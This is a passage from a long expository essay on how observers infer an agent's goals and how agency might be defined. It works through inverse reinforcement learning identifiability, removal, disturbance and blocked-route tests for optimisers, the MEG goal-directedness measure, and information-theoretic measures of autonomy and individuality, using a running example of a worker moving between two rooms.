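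The best-fitting chance of a goal change after each move was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. These are estimates of what viewers expected from dots in a maze, and they depend on the task. In the second experiment, for instance, the instructions said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have made changes of goal seem more likely.

### Counting the same evidence many times

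Slow movement can make an observer far too confident. Suppose that at each step the worker stays where she is out of habit with probability 0.9, and otherwise chooses a room afresh, picking the assigned one nine times in ten. She still spends 90% of her time in the assigned room, so a single sighting still gives 0.531 bits. But an observer who sees her in A at ten steps in a row, and treats the sightings as independent, will put the odds that she was sent there at 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, to one. The correct odds are about 19 to one. A worker sent to B who happens to be in A will still be there at the next step with probability 0.91, so each repeated sighting is only slight evidence against B.

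The observer can correct this by using a model that includes the habit, replacing P(X_i | G) with P(X_i | X_{i−1}, G). Leaving about 50 steps between glances also works, because by then the habit has almost no effect. Both methods require knowing how slowly the worker would move regardless of her goal.

Repeated mistakes cause the same problem and can be harder to notice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, so an observer who assumes that errors are random will go wrong when the same error keeps happening. The false floor plan is an example, because a single mistake keeps sending the worker to the wrong room. A worker sent to A with a good plan behaves exactly like one sent to B with a false plan. If one worker in a hundred has a false plan, then no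 number of sightings can raise the odds about a worker's assignment above 99 to one, and the information about that assignment levels off at 0.919 bits instead of reaching 1.

### Different goals, same behaviour

As Baker and colleagues note, infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour. If a man takes a crooked route home, a list of subgoals at every bend will fit his path better than the single goal of getting home. Bayes' rule counteracts this if complicated goals have lower prior probabilities. A large detour is then evidence for a subgoal, because it is unlikely to happen by accident, and so are detours to the same place from several starting points. In their third experiment, 23 viewers watched up to four paths and then predicted a new one. The viewers' predictions followed this pattern and had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a model that allowed one subgoal.

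More data can separate those explanations, but some differences between goals never show in behaviour. Most of the theory on this concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which describes a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that might happen. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and there are always many. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* mentions the simplest, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because they all earn the same total.

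Ng and Russell chose among the candidate rewards by favouring those that made the observed policy much better than its alternatives. This is a sensible convention, but not evidence about what the agent wants. Assuming noisy choices, as Baker and colleagues do, removes one degenerate solution, which is zero reward. An agent with no preferences would then move at random, so a long stretch of purposeful movement is strong evidence against zero reward.

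Other ambiguities remain even with noisy choices and unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group together reward functions that a given kind of data cannot tell apart. They prove that, under two standard models of noisy choice, a policy determines the reward function except for two kinds of change that leave the policy the same.

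One is potential shaping, which Ng and others had studied earlier. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for a doorway and 0 everywhere else. Entering the doorway adds 9 to the agent's reward. Leaving one step later subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9 at the time of entering, so the two cancel. If the agent stays in the doorway forever, it loses 1 at every step, and these losses also add up to 9 after discounting. In general, the discounted changes in reward along any endless path from s_0 add up to −Φ(s_0). An observer therefore can't tell whether the agent values the doorway in itself and dislikes leaving it, or only passes through on the way to something else.

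The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, shifts reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose a faulty lift takes a worker to the first or second floor with equal probability. She will use it equally often whether the floors are worth 10 and 0 to her or 5 each, because the average is 5 in both cases.

An agent that never makes mistakes reveals even less. Its choices show which action is best but not by how much. With a noisy agent, an observer who knows how noisy it is can infer that margin from how often it errs. A perfect agent also avoids many states altogether. If a worker never goes down to the cellar, we can infer only that the cellar isn't worth the trip.

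Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity is often harmless, since any reward in the right class is enough to find the best policy for the same building. The ambiguity can matter if the building changes. If an engineer repairs the lift so that it always goes to the second floor, a worker who values the floors at 10 and 0 will stop using it sooner than one who values them at 5 each. They prove that if the results of an action change at all, the old behaviour may place no limit on the expected reward for that action in the new setting. This result depends on letting the reward vary with where an action leads.

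### Learning from more than one situation

In Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, rewards depend only on the current state and the action, which rules out the ambiguity of the lift. Their agent also has a small incentive to vary its actions, of strength λ. If the observer knows the agent's policy π(a|s), the rules of the environment and the values of λ and γ, then every reward function that fits has the form

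f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The function v gives the value of being in each state, counting all future rewards, and the observer can choose it freely. With two rooms and two possible actions in each, there are four rewards to find. The policy supplies only two independent numbers, one for each room, because the probabilities of the two actions must add up to 1. That leaves two numbers undetermined.

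A longer trajectory doesn't help an observer tell whether an agent takes an action for its immediate reward or for what follows. Cao and colleagues show that one endless trajectory is enough to learn the policy exactly, if the agent keeps returning to every state. But the policy reflects only the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what follows. For example, a worker who keeps pressing a button that opens the canteen door may enjoy pressing it, or she may want to get into the canteen.

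Someone could separate the two by disconnecting the button and seeing whether she still presses it. Cao and colleagues prove that observing policies in two situations can determine the reward up to a constant, and adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. The situations must have the same reward but differ enough in their discount factors or in the effects of actions. Changing the discount factor would also reveal the doorway bonus above. With γ at 0.5, entering the doorway still earns 9, but leaving on the next step loses the equivalent of only 5, so an agent with that reward would start making detours to the doorway.

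A deadline can also help an observer infer the reward. On its last move before the deadline, an agent has almost no future to consider, so its choice mainly reflects immediate reward. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can determine the reward up to a constant by comparing behaviour at different times before the deadline, if the reward doesn't change over time, any reward for the final state is known, and the environment offers enough variety of paths. The observer has to watch many episodes instead of one long one.

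An observer can infer a goal only if the goal lasts long enough for evidence to build up. These results imply that the goal must also stay the same when circumstances change. If disconnecting the button made the worker give up on lunch, we could learn little from her behaviour afterwards about what she wanted before. Cao and colleagues also warn that when two situations are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

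The theory also assumes that the observer knows how the agent discounts the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that earlier formal work on identifiability, including work by Skalse and Cao and their colleagues, assumed exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. Suppose a commuter values a reward r that is D minutes away at r/(1 + D). A café worth 6 is ten minutes away, and her workplace, worth 10, is five minutes further on. When she sets out, the café is worth 0.55 and work 0.63, so she heads for work. At the café door, they are worth 6 and 1.67, so she goes in. An observer who assumes exponential discounting will conclude that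 her goal changed on the way, although her rewards stayed the same.

### Designing an environment that reveals goals

In goal recognition design, computer scientists arrange an environment so that an agent's goal becomes clear sooner. They try to reduce the environment's worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of moves an agent can make without revealing its goal. To calculate it, they find the longest sequence of moves that could begin a plan for either of two goals, and take the largest figure over all pairs of goals. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) credits the measure to Keren, Gal and Karpas.

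For the corridor with a fork at the end, the figure is nine steps. Moving the fork to the entrance, so that each room has its own corridor, reduces the figure to zero, even though the worker walks just as far. A stricter version of the measure compares individual plans, for observers who want to know an agent's route as well as its destination. Designers can also use the same methods to create environments that keep goals private.

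Worst-case distinctiveness measures how long a goal could stay hidden, however unlikely that is. In the two-room example, any sequence of rooms is possible under either assignment, so the measure, applied strictly, sets no limit. Yet ten glances provide, on average, 0.997 of the 1 bit of information about the goal. The measure suits agents that follow their plans exactly, but noisy behaviour requires one based on probabilities.

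### Separating goals from mistakes

The methods so far all assume something about how well the agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to work out both p and R from it.

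Any reward fits if the planner is strange enough. For a worker who always goes to room A, the possibilities include:

- she wants to be in A and plans well
- she wants to avoid A and plans as badly as possible
- she wants nothing and goes to A whatever the rewards are
- she wants only to make exactly the movements she makes

Watching her in more buildings wouldn't settle the matter, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does there. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't settle it either, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. The last two explanations are little more than descriptions of the behaviour, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the second explanation, adds only a few symbols to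 the program. They argue that a realistic account of someone's desires and biases would be longer than these degenerate ones.

This last step is open to doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by showing how much detail a realistic account would need and noting that nobody has found a simple one. But human behaviour is complicated, and a realistic account of desires and biases could still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument might also prove too much, since a similar one could be made against relying on simplicity in physics. A law of nature that simply lists all events would "explain" everything that has ever happened, yet physicists find simplicity a useful guide.

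The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's initial probability, the few bits needed for the reversal make the reversed pair somewhat less likely than the original. But the size of that penalty depends on the programming language, and more observation can't increase it, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the worker get what she wants, though not to someone who only wants to predict what she will do.

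Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone can't supply the "normative assumptions" an observer needs, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They think people already share such assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues provided assumptions of this kind by telling viewers that the aliens were intelligent and that each was moving towards a goal.

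## Does a long-lasting trace show that a system has a goal?

Suppose a bag contains two coins. One lands heads nine times in ten, and the other lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it all day. If we write A for heads and B for tails, any sequence of tosses is as likely as the same sequence of rooms for the worker, so every information figure for the worker also applies to the coin.

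The marble on the tilted tray also matched the worker's figures. No statistic calculated from these records could distinguish the coin from the worker, because any such statistic depends only on how probable each record is, and those probabilities are the same for both. If the worker has a goal and the coin doesn't, we have to look for the difference outside these records.

Other things without goals keep far more information. A one-terabyte hard disk full of compressed files can hold 8 trillion bits unchanged for years. If a planet circles its star at a known, steady rate, knowing which degree of its orbit it occupies today gives 8.5 bits about its position at any later date. The behaviour of flies also shows correlations over long periods, although nobody has identified a goal behind them.

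### Goals without lasting traces

A system can also have a goal that leaves no lasting trace. If the manager tosses a new coin at every step and the worker obeys each order nine times in ten, each location gives 0.531 bits about the order in force at that moment. But successive locations are independent, so her record looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. Many everyday goals are this brief. A driver who swerves to avoid a cyclist has a clear goal for two seconds, and the car's position an hour later gives no information about it.

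A trace can also end because the agent reaches its goal. If one person is searching the house for her keys and another for his glasses, their movements differ during the search. Once both have found what they were looking for and left for work, someone watching them can no longer tell who was looking for what. As earlier examples showed, an agent may also conceal its goal until the last possible move, or have the same goal as every other agent in the comparison.

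We can deal with most of these cases by narrowing the claim. An experimenter can assign different goals and observe the agents only while they still hold those goals, at moments when the goals call for different actions. The coin is a more serious problem, because an experimenter who chooses which coin to toss will get the same figures as one who chooses the worker's room. To tell the two apart, we have to interfere with the system in other ways.

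### Taking the system away

In the comments on Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), a reader pointed out that a messy room often becomes tidier after a person enters it, while a rock in the corner has almost no effect on the room. Wentworth agreed that this is why we don't think of a rock as an optimiser, something that steers the world towards particular states. This suggests a removal test, in which we take the system away and check whether its surroundings lose the information. The test excludes the rock and a hard disk that nobody reads.

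But the coin passes once something else depends on it. If heads turns on a lamp in room A and tails turns on a lamp in room B, the lamps give 0.531 bits of information about which coin is in use, and without the coin they give none. A thermostat also passes, because without it the house's temperature no longer depends on the dial setting.

The removal test can also pick out the wrong part of a system. Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) discusses Daniel Filan's question of whether a person's liver is an optimiser. Someone without a working liver couldn't earn money, but it would be absurd to conclude that the liver is trying to earn money. Flint replies that we often can't single out the part that does the optimising, just as we can't say whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. He would ask about the whole system instead.

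In other cases the test is too strict. If a colleague takes over the worker's assignment whenever she is away, removing her changes nothing, even though she had the goal.

### Disturbing the outcome

Flint's own definition suggests a better test. An optimising system, as he defines it, tends to move from a wide range of starting conditions towards a small set of targets, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. Builders working on a house pass this test, because they rebuild a wall if vandals knock it down. A satellite fails, because it settles into a new orbit when nudged and doesn't tend to return to the old one. A bottle cap also fails, because it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that we move outside.

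One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce

(x² − 2)²

Each adjustment is 0.001 times the slope of this function. If someone overwrites the guess with 10 while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.414. Near the answer, the remaining error halves about every 43 steps. If the new guess is −1, however, the program settles on −1.414, which makes the function equally small, so Flint overstates the result in describing the program as recovering from any number. A test of this kind therefore has to specify the size and type of disturbance.

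The disturbance test counts against the idea that lasting information marks a goal, because a system that restores an outcome also erases the evidence of what disturbed it. Suppose someone has left a room either four degrees too warm or four degrees too cold, with equal probability, and a thermostat with a heater and an air conditioner halves the error every ten minutes. A visitor's thermometer has random errors with a standard deviation of one degree. At first, a reading gives almost 1 bit of information about whether the room was left too warm or too cold. After 20 minutes it gives 0.49 bits, and after an hour 0.003. But if we push a satellite into either a higher or a lower orbit, with equal probability, its orbit gives the full bit for as long as nothing else moves it. The satellite has no goal, yet it keeps information about its disturbance for longer than the thermostat system does.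 Information about the thermostat's setting does last, but we can detect it only by comparing different settings.

The thermostat passes the disturbance test, but so does the coin. If we switch the lamps by hand, the next toss lights the usual lamp again nine times in ten. A marble in a bowl also passes, because it rolls back to the bottom from wherever we push it.

Philosophers knew about this difficulty long before Flint's essay. Ernest Nagel held that goal-directed behaviour has two features. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes them as persistence, the tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to reach that trajectory from different starting points. Mark Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that marbles in bowls and swinging pendulums have both features, and he calls the task of excluding them the "equilibrium problem".

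Bedau considers several extra conditions for goal-directedness and finds a counterexample to each. Requiring at least two independent restoring forces doesn't exclude a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, which gravity and magnetism both pull back but which has no goal. Requiring those forces to work in coordination excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that together keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water. Nagel suggested that the balance between disturbing and restoring forces must come from how the system is built, as in a steam engine whose governor controls its speed. But a marble's return also depends on how the bowl is built, and the marble no longer returns if we smash the bowl. Requiring a complicated chain of causes doesn't help either, because we can always build a more complicated pendulum.

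Bedau concludes that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value for anyone. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the same movements would serve a goal. This strongly challenges any test based on behaviour, because the marble could follow the same path in both cases. But value doesn't seem to settle every case, since a man searching the house for one more cigarette is pursuing a goal even if reaching it does him no good.

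Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimising system, but a weak one, because it recovers from only a few kinds of disturbance. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system also recover from a barrier across the slope, because the robot can lift the ball over it.

### Blocking the usual route

A third test is to put a barrier across the system's usual route to an outcome and see whether it finds another. William James proposed a very similar test in 1890, in a passage quoted in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo climbs over a wall that separates him from Juliet. Air bubbles rising through a pail of water get trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same position explores until it finds the way down and around the rim.

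The coin fails the blocked-route test. If we cut the wire to the lamp in room A, heads will come up as often as before, but the coin will have no other way to light that lamp. If the corridor to a worker's room is locked, she can take the stairs, provided she knows the building.

This test has to be based on the outcome, not on information alone, because goal information can survive a blockage that the agent has failed to get around. After we cut the wire, an observer can still see whether the lamp in room B comes on, and this gives the same 0.531 bits about which coin is in use. Similarly, a worker who stands pushing at a locked door reveals where she wants to go, even though she hasn't got through.

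| | Surroundings lose the information when we remove it | Outcome recovers when we disturb it | Finds another route when we block the usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a room | No | No | No |
| Hard disk whose files someone uses | Yes | No | No |
| Biased coin connected to lamps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat with one heater | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker who knows the building | Yes | Yes | Yes |

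If the boiler breaks down, an ordinary thermostat keeps signalling for heat. An engineer could connect a second heater that comes on when the first has no effect. The thermostat would then pass the test if the boiler broke, but would still fail if both heaters broke. The result therefore depends on how many obstacles a system can get around, and the test gives no natural threshold for having a goal.

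Some things without goals also get around obstacles. When a landslide blocks a river, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point and continues to the sea. We could exclude the river by requiring a detour that first leads away from the target, as when the frog swims down to reach the air above, but this would also exclude simple creatures that seem to have aims. For example, a fly trying to get out of a room may buzz against the window for hours while the door behind it is open.

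### Optimising at a distance

Wentworth starts with a familiar way to model an agent: draw a boundary around it and call the influences going out "actions" and those coming in "observations". We can do the same with a rock, and say that its goal is to do exactly what it does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the same point about every system with outputs, and suggests that a rock might have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

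Wentworth proposes that an agent should optimise something far away from itself, meaning that many causal layers lie between the two. For example, someone planning a party acts now to bring about an event next week, and the layers might be the states of the world at each moment in between. According to the Telephone Theorem, only information that the layers conserve almost perfectly can travel that far. Wentworth therefore redefines an agent's actions as the part of its influence that reaches the distant thing. The host's actions then include sending invitations but not the collisions between the host's hair and the surrounding air.

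This idea is about whether an agent's influence on the world lasts long enough to reach its target, whereas goal information is about what the agent's behaviour reveals about its goal.

He raises an objection himself, based on dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from a distant outcome to find the value of each action now. If an agent has a utility function u, which assigns a number to each distant outcome X, we can define a utility function over its actions A that leads to the same choices:

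u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

The right-hand side is the average utility of the outcome if the agent takes action A. Suppose a host wants as many guests as possible, and posted invitations bring 20 on average while emails bring 15. We could equally say that the host values posting at 20 and emailing at 15, without mentioning the party. Optimising a distant outcome is therefore always equivalent to optimising something nearby.

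Wentworth replies that the converse doesn't hold. Suppose a man prefers doodling in blue to red, and burns every doodle the same evening. If the colour makes no difference to X, the state of the world next week, then E[u(X) | do(blue)] and E[u(X) | do(red)] are equal for every utility function u, so no goal about next week can explain his preference.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the definition separates agents from everything else. Wentworth admits that he hadn't yet shown that only some systems optimise at a distance. The doodler example shows that some preferences can't be about the distant future. But for any system with a lasting effect, we can invent a distant goal that consists of exactly that effect. We could say that a planet's goal is to be where it will be in a thousand years.

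Comments on the post raise the same problem. One reader objected that bacteria follow chemicals that are right next to them. Wentworth answered that bacteria, like people, are optimising their own future state, which is far away in time, but so is a rock's future state. Another reader recalled a story, which they couldn't trace, about a lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann. If success in evolution meant passing information into the future instead of having descendants, atoms would be very successful, because most of them are so stable. By that standard, a rock would also count as successful. Leon Lang asked whether a laser beam that carries the text of the Bible into space and never hits anything is optimising its own future state, and he was inclined to say it is.

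Wentworth said in the same discussion that his post set out only some necessary conditions. He said the optimisation should also survive changes in the environment, a condition the post didn't address, and that this was why a rock doesn't look like an optimiser. So distance alone can't exclude the rock, and the idea also needs something like the disturbance test.

Adam Shimi, who had first suggested to Wentworth that distance might matter, raised a different problem, which is that an agent may have a goal but be bad at pursuing it. Its behaviour can then look aimless to anyone who doesn't already understand how it works. For example, a host whose invitations all get lost in the post has no effect on who comes to the party. Shimi thought it was easy to tell a human from a rock, and that the hard cases were unfamiliar systems we have little data about. Looking for distant influence can't reveal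 an incompetent agent's goal, because the incompetence removes that influence.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

If we can invent a goal for anything, we might ask instead whether doing so is useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns his idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

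They first choose a utility function and list every average utility that an agent could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each one, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions for agents of every level of skill, without assuming anything about them beyond how well they do. In simple cases, these policies follow the same noisy choice rule as inverse planning, with probabilities proportional to e^{βU}, where U is an action's expected utility. MEG is how much better the best of these policies predicts the actual behaviour than random guessing does:

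MEG = max over π′ of E[Σ (log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log 1/n)]

Here D is a decision, n is the number of options, π′ is one of the predicting policies, and the sum runs over all decisions.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor based on the goal of reaching the cheese also chooses the cheese 80% of the time, which gives a score of 0.28 bits. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 1 bit. One that moves at random scores zero, as does any system that can't affect the thing it supposedly wants. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well in reverse.

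For the worker, MEG is 0.531 bits per step if we assume that she wants to be in her assigned room. This equals the goal information only because the manager uses a fair coin. Goal information compares her behaviour with the average over the possible assignments, while MEG compares it with random choice. If the manager sends everyone to A, goal information drops to zero and MEG stays at 0.531. Over ten steps, MEG rises to 5.31 bits because it adds up the evidence against random behaviour, but goal information can't exceed the 1 bit in the coin toss.

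MEG therefore doesn't require anything to last. A single decision is enough for a positive score, and a worker who gets a new order at every step scores as highly as one who keeps the same order all day. This seems right for goals that last only a moment, so slow decay of information can't be a general requirement for having a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that fits well with the dynamic-programming objection. If S includes everything through which an agent's decisions affect a later target T, then

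MEG for T ≤ MEG for S

An agent that is goal-directed towards next week must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow, so we can find the evidence without waiting until next week. Across successive layers, the score can fall or stay the same but never rises. The doodler who always picks blue gets the maximum score for his own choice of pen and zero for the state of the world next week. This lets us measure Wentworth's idea by asking how far from a system its score stays high.

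However, the coin gets the same score as the worker if we treat each toss as a decision and the lamps as its target. A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm gets the maximum score. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, and "it wants the lamp in A to be on" predicts the 0.9-heads coin very well. Someone who knows the coin's bias could predict the tosses equally well without mentioning a goal, but MEG compares the goal-based prediction only with random guessing.

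Incompetence lowers an agent's MEG score, as we would expect from Shimi's objection. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. When they made a good policy take random actions increasingly often, its score fell towards zero. They also found that optimal behaviour scored less when the target area was larger, because easy goals provide less evidence of deliberate pursuit. They advise treating a low score as a lack of evidence, since the agent may be pursuing something nobody thought to measure.

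A system's score depends heavily on what we measure. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if we allow enough utility functions, which is the problem of the rock again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables. Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), argue that such measures can't be objective because they show only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a fair description of MEG, but once someone has chosen the variables and utility functions, how well they predict behaviour is objective.

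MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations that actually arise. If a worker has always taken the same corridor, the score can't show whether she wants to reach the room or takes the corridor out of habit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour, but leave this to future work. Blocking the corridor would be one example.

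### Storing a goal and keeping it stable

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a contribution to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, gives lasting information a more central role. It proposes intervention tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. Its framework covers simple dynamical systems, living organisms and AI systems such as language models.

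On this approach, the system itself, and not just its trajectory, has to hold the lasting information and protect it. This excludes the satellite, which has no mechanism for protecting its orbit. But this condition can't be sufficient, because many computers meet it by keeping several copies of a file and repairing any that become damaged. The stored information also has to be about a goal, and we still need a way to tell what makes it so.

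Flint's notion of retargetability offers one test. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a new target that it pursues as robustly as the old one. Changing a few values in a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A thermostat does well on this test, because turning the dial slightly from 20 degrees to 18 makes it hold the new temperature despite open windows and warm afternoons. The repaired file does not, because altering every copy changes what the computer preserves but gives it no new outcome to pursue in the outside world.

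Retargetability and stability can conflict, however. A thermostat is easy to retarget because nothing in it reverses a change to the dial. But a worker who regularly checks her note against the rota will undo any change to the note, so an experimenter would have to change the rota as well to retarget her.

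## Can agency be defined by dependence across time?

Researchers in artificial life and theoretical biology have proposed several measures of how far a system's past determines its future. They intended these as measures of autonomy or individuality, not agency. But if agents are simply systems that carry information forward in time, they should score high on these measures, and rocks and hard disks should score low.

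### Measuring autonomy

In *Autonomy* (2008), Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues begin by dividing the world into a system and its environment. If S_t is the system's state at step t and E_t is the environment's, their first measure of autonomy is

A = I(S_{t+1}; S_t | E_t, E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m})

This is how much the system's present state helps predict its next state, given the recent history of the environment.

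The measure includes the environment because a system can seem to determine its own future when it is only following something in its environment that changes slowly. Suppose each of the worker's two rooms has a lamp, and exactly one lamp is lit at each step. Nine times in ten, the same lamp stays lit at the next step. The worker always goes to the room where the lamp was lit a step earlier. Her successive rooms share 0.531 bits of information, but anyone who can see the lamps knows where she will go next, so A is zero. If she ignored the lamps and stayed where she was nine times in ten out of habit, A would be 0.531 bits.

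Bertschinger and colleagues say that the measure works well when the system can't influence its environment. The trouble starts when it can. Suppose the worker with the habit sets off a motion sensor, which lights the lamp in whichever room she is in. She moves exactly as before, but A drops to zero, because the lamps now show where she is and her room adds nothing to that. The measure gives the lamps credit for a regularity that she produced. When the system has full control of its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore leave the environment out:

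A* = I(S_{t+1}; S_t)

This restores her 0.531 bits. But the worker who follows the slow lamps also gets 0.531 bits under A*, so we need to know what controls what to choose between the two measures.

Observation can't settle the matter when the system and the environment influence each other. For cases where we know how they interact, Bertschinger and colleagues suggest a causal version of the measure, based on the effect of setting the system's state from outside. If we move the worker with the habit to a room chosen by coin toss, she will still be there at the next step nine times in ten, which gives 0.531 bits. If we do the same to the worker who follows the lamps, it doesn't affect where she goes next, so the score is zero.

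Some cases remain unclear even then. Suppose a bell rings at random on half of the steps, and the worker changes rooms whenever it rings. Neither her present room nor the bell alone helps predict her next room, but together they determine it. A is 1 bit and A* is zero. Bertschinger and colleagues call such interactions synergetic, and conclude that the result cannot be credited to the system or the environment alone.

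### Autonomy and memory

A system's present state can help predict its next one only if something in it carries over, so these measures are closely tied to memory. Bertschinger reports this relationship in a 2009 summary, also titled *Autonomy*.

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, tested the measure on small artificial neural networks that had evolved in simulation to follow a path. Symbols along the path told an agent to turn left or right. The symbols had fixed meanings in one version of the task, but in two others the meanings changed from trial to trial, so an agent did best if it worked them out and remembered them. Albantakis calculated A for the 97 agents that completed every path, using their last four sensor readings as the environment. A was close to zero for agents whose symbols had fixed meanings and about 1 bit for the rest.

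That bit was probably the agent's memory of which symbol meant which turn. But the agent had learned this from its environment, and Albantakis points out that the score might therefore fall to zero if the calculation used a longer history of sensor readings. With a long enough history, A might measure only the random noise inside the system. Albantakis argues that we shouldn't discount memory altogether, because it lets an agent respond to more than what is in front of it.

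The same objection applies to goals that come from outside. If the manager tells the worker her assignment in the morning, and we include that conversation in the environment's history, her memory of it no longer counts towards her autonomy, although her memory of a room she had picked at random in her head would count.

The same measures can track how a system uses its memory. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, trained one agent to collect food on a grid and another to repeat a sequence of actions from memory. They split A and A* into components, some of which correlated strongly with the agents' rewards and with their behaviour when their observations were disturbed.

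### Individuals as carriers of information

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) define individuals as aggregates that propagate information from their past into their future. They want a definition that doesn't rely on membranes or reproduction, so that people could recognise life on another planet without knowing what form it took. Under this definition, individuality can come in degrees, and one individual can contain others, as an ant colony contains ants.

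They start from the total information that the system and its environment provide about the system's next state. We can divide it in two ways:

I(S_{t+1}; S_t, E_t) = I(S_{t+1}; S_t) + I(S_{t+1}; E_t | S_t)

I(S_{t+1}; S_t, E_t) = I(S_{t+1}; E_t) + I(S_{t+1}; S_t | E_t)

The first line gives the system credit for everything that its own state could have predicted, and the second gives the environment the same advantage. Krakauer and colleagues take their three forms of individuality from these terms:

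- Organismal individuality, A* = I(S_{t+1}; S_t), is high for a well-adapted organism, which carries information about its surroundings as well as private information that it needs to function.
- Colonial individuality, A = I(S_{t+1}; S_t | E_t), suits many microbes, which share little information with their surroundings and regulate themselves by constantly interacting with them.
- Environmentally determined individuality, nC = I(S_{t+1}; E_t | S_t), suits a vortex in a fluid, which depends on a temperature difference around it.

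nC stands for "not closed", because the measure is zero when the environment adds nothing to what can be predicted from the system's own state. It resembles plasticity, but measures influence on the system's state rather than on its actions.

For the worker, with her room as the system and the lamps or the bell as the environment, the scores are:

| Worker's behaviour | Organismal, A* | Colonial, A | Environmental, nC |
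|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put nine times in ten, ignores random lamps | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Follows lamps that change at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Follows lamps that stay the same nine times in ten | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Stays put nine times in ten, and the lamps follow her | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Changes rooms when a bell rings at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

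The second and third rows describe the same worker following the same rule. Only the lamps have changed, yet about half of her score has moved from the environmental column to the organismal one. Krakauer and colleagues found a similar shift in a simulation of two interacting units. When they gave the environment a memory, the system could predict from its own state what had previously been information from outside, which they describe as internalising the flow. The worker hasn't learned anything, so that description suits her less well than it may suit an animal that has adapted to the seasons.

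Krakauer and colleagues explain the differences between the columns by dividing the information about the next state into four parts: what is unique to the system, what is unique to the environment, what is shared (available from either), and what is available only from both together. A* is the system's unique part plus the shared part, while A is the system's unique part plus the part that requires both. In the slow-lamp example all 0.531 bits are shared, and in the bell example the whole bit requires both. Researchers still disagree about how to calculate the four parts in general.

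### A rock, a disk, a bacterium and a worker

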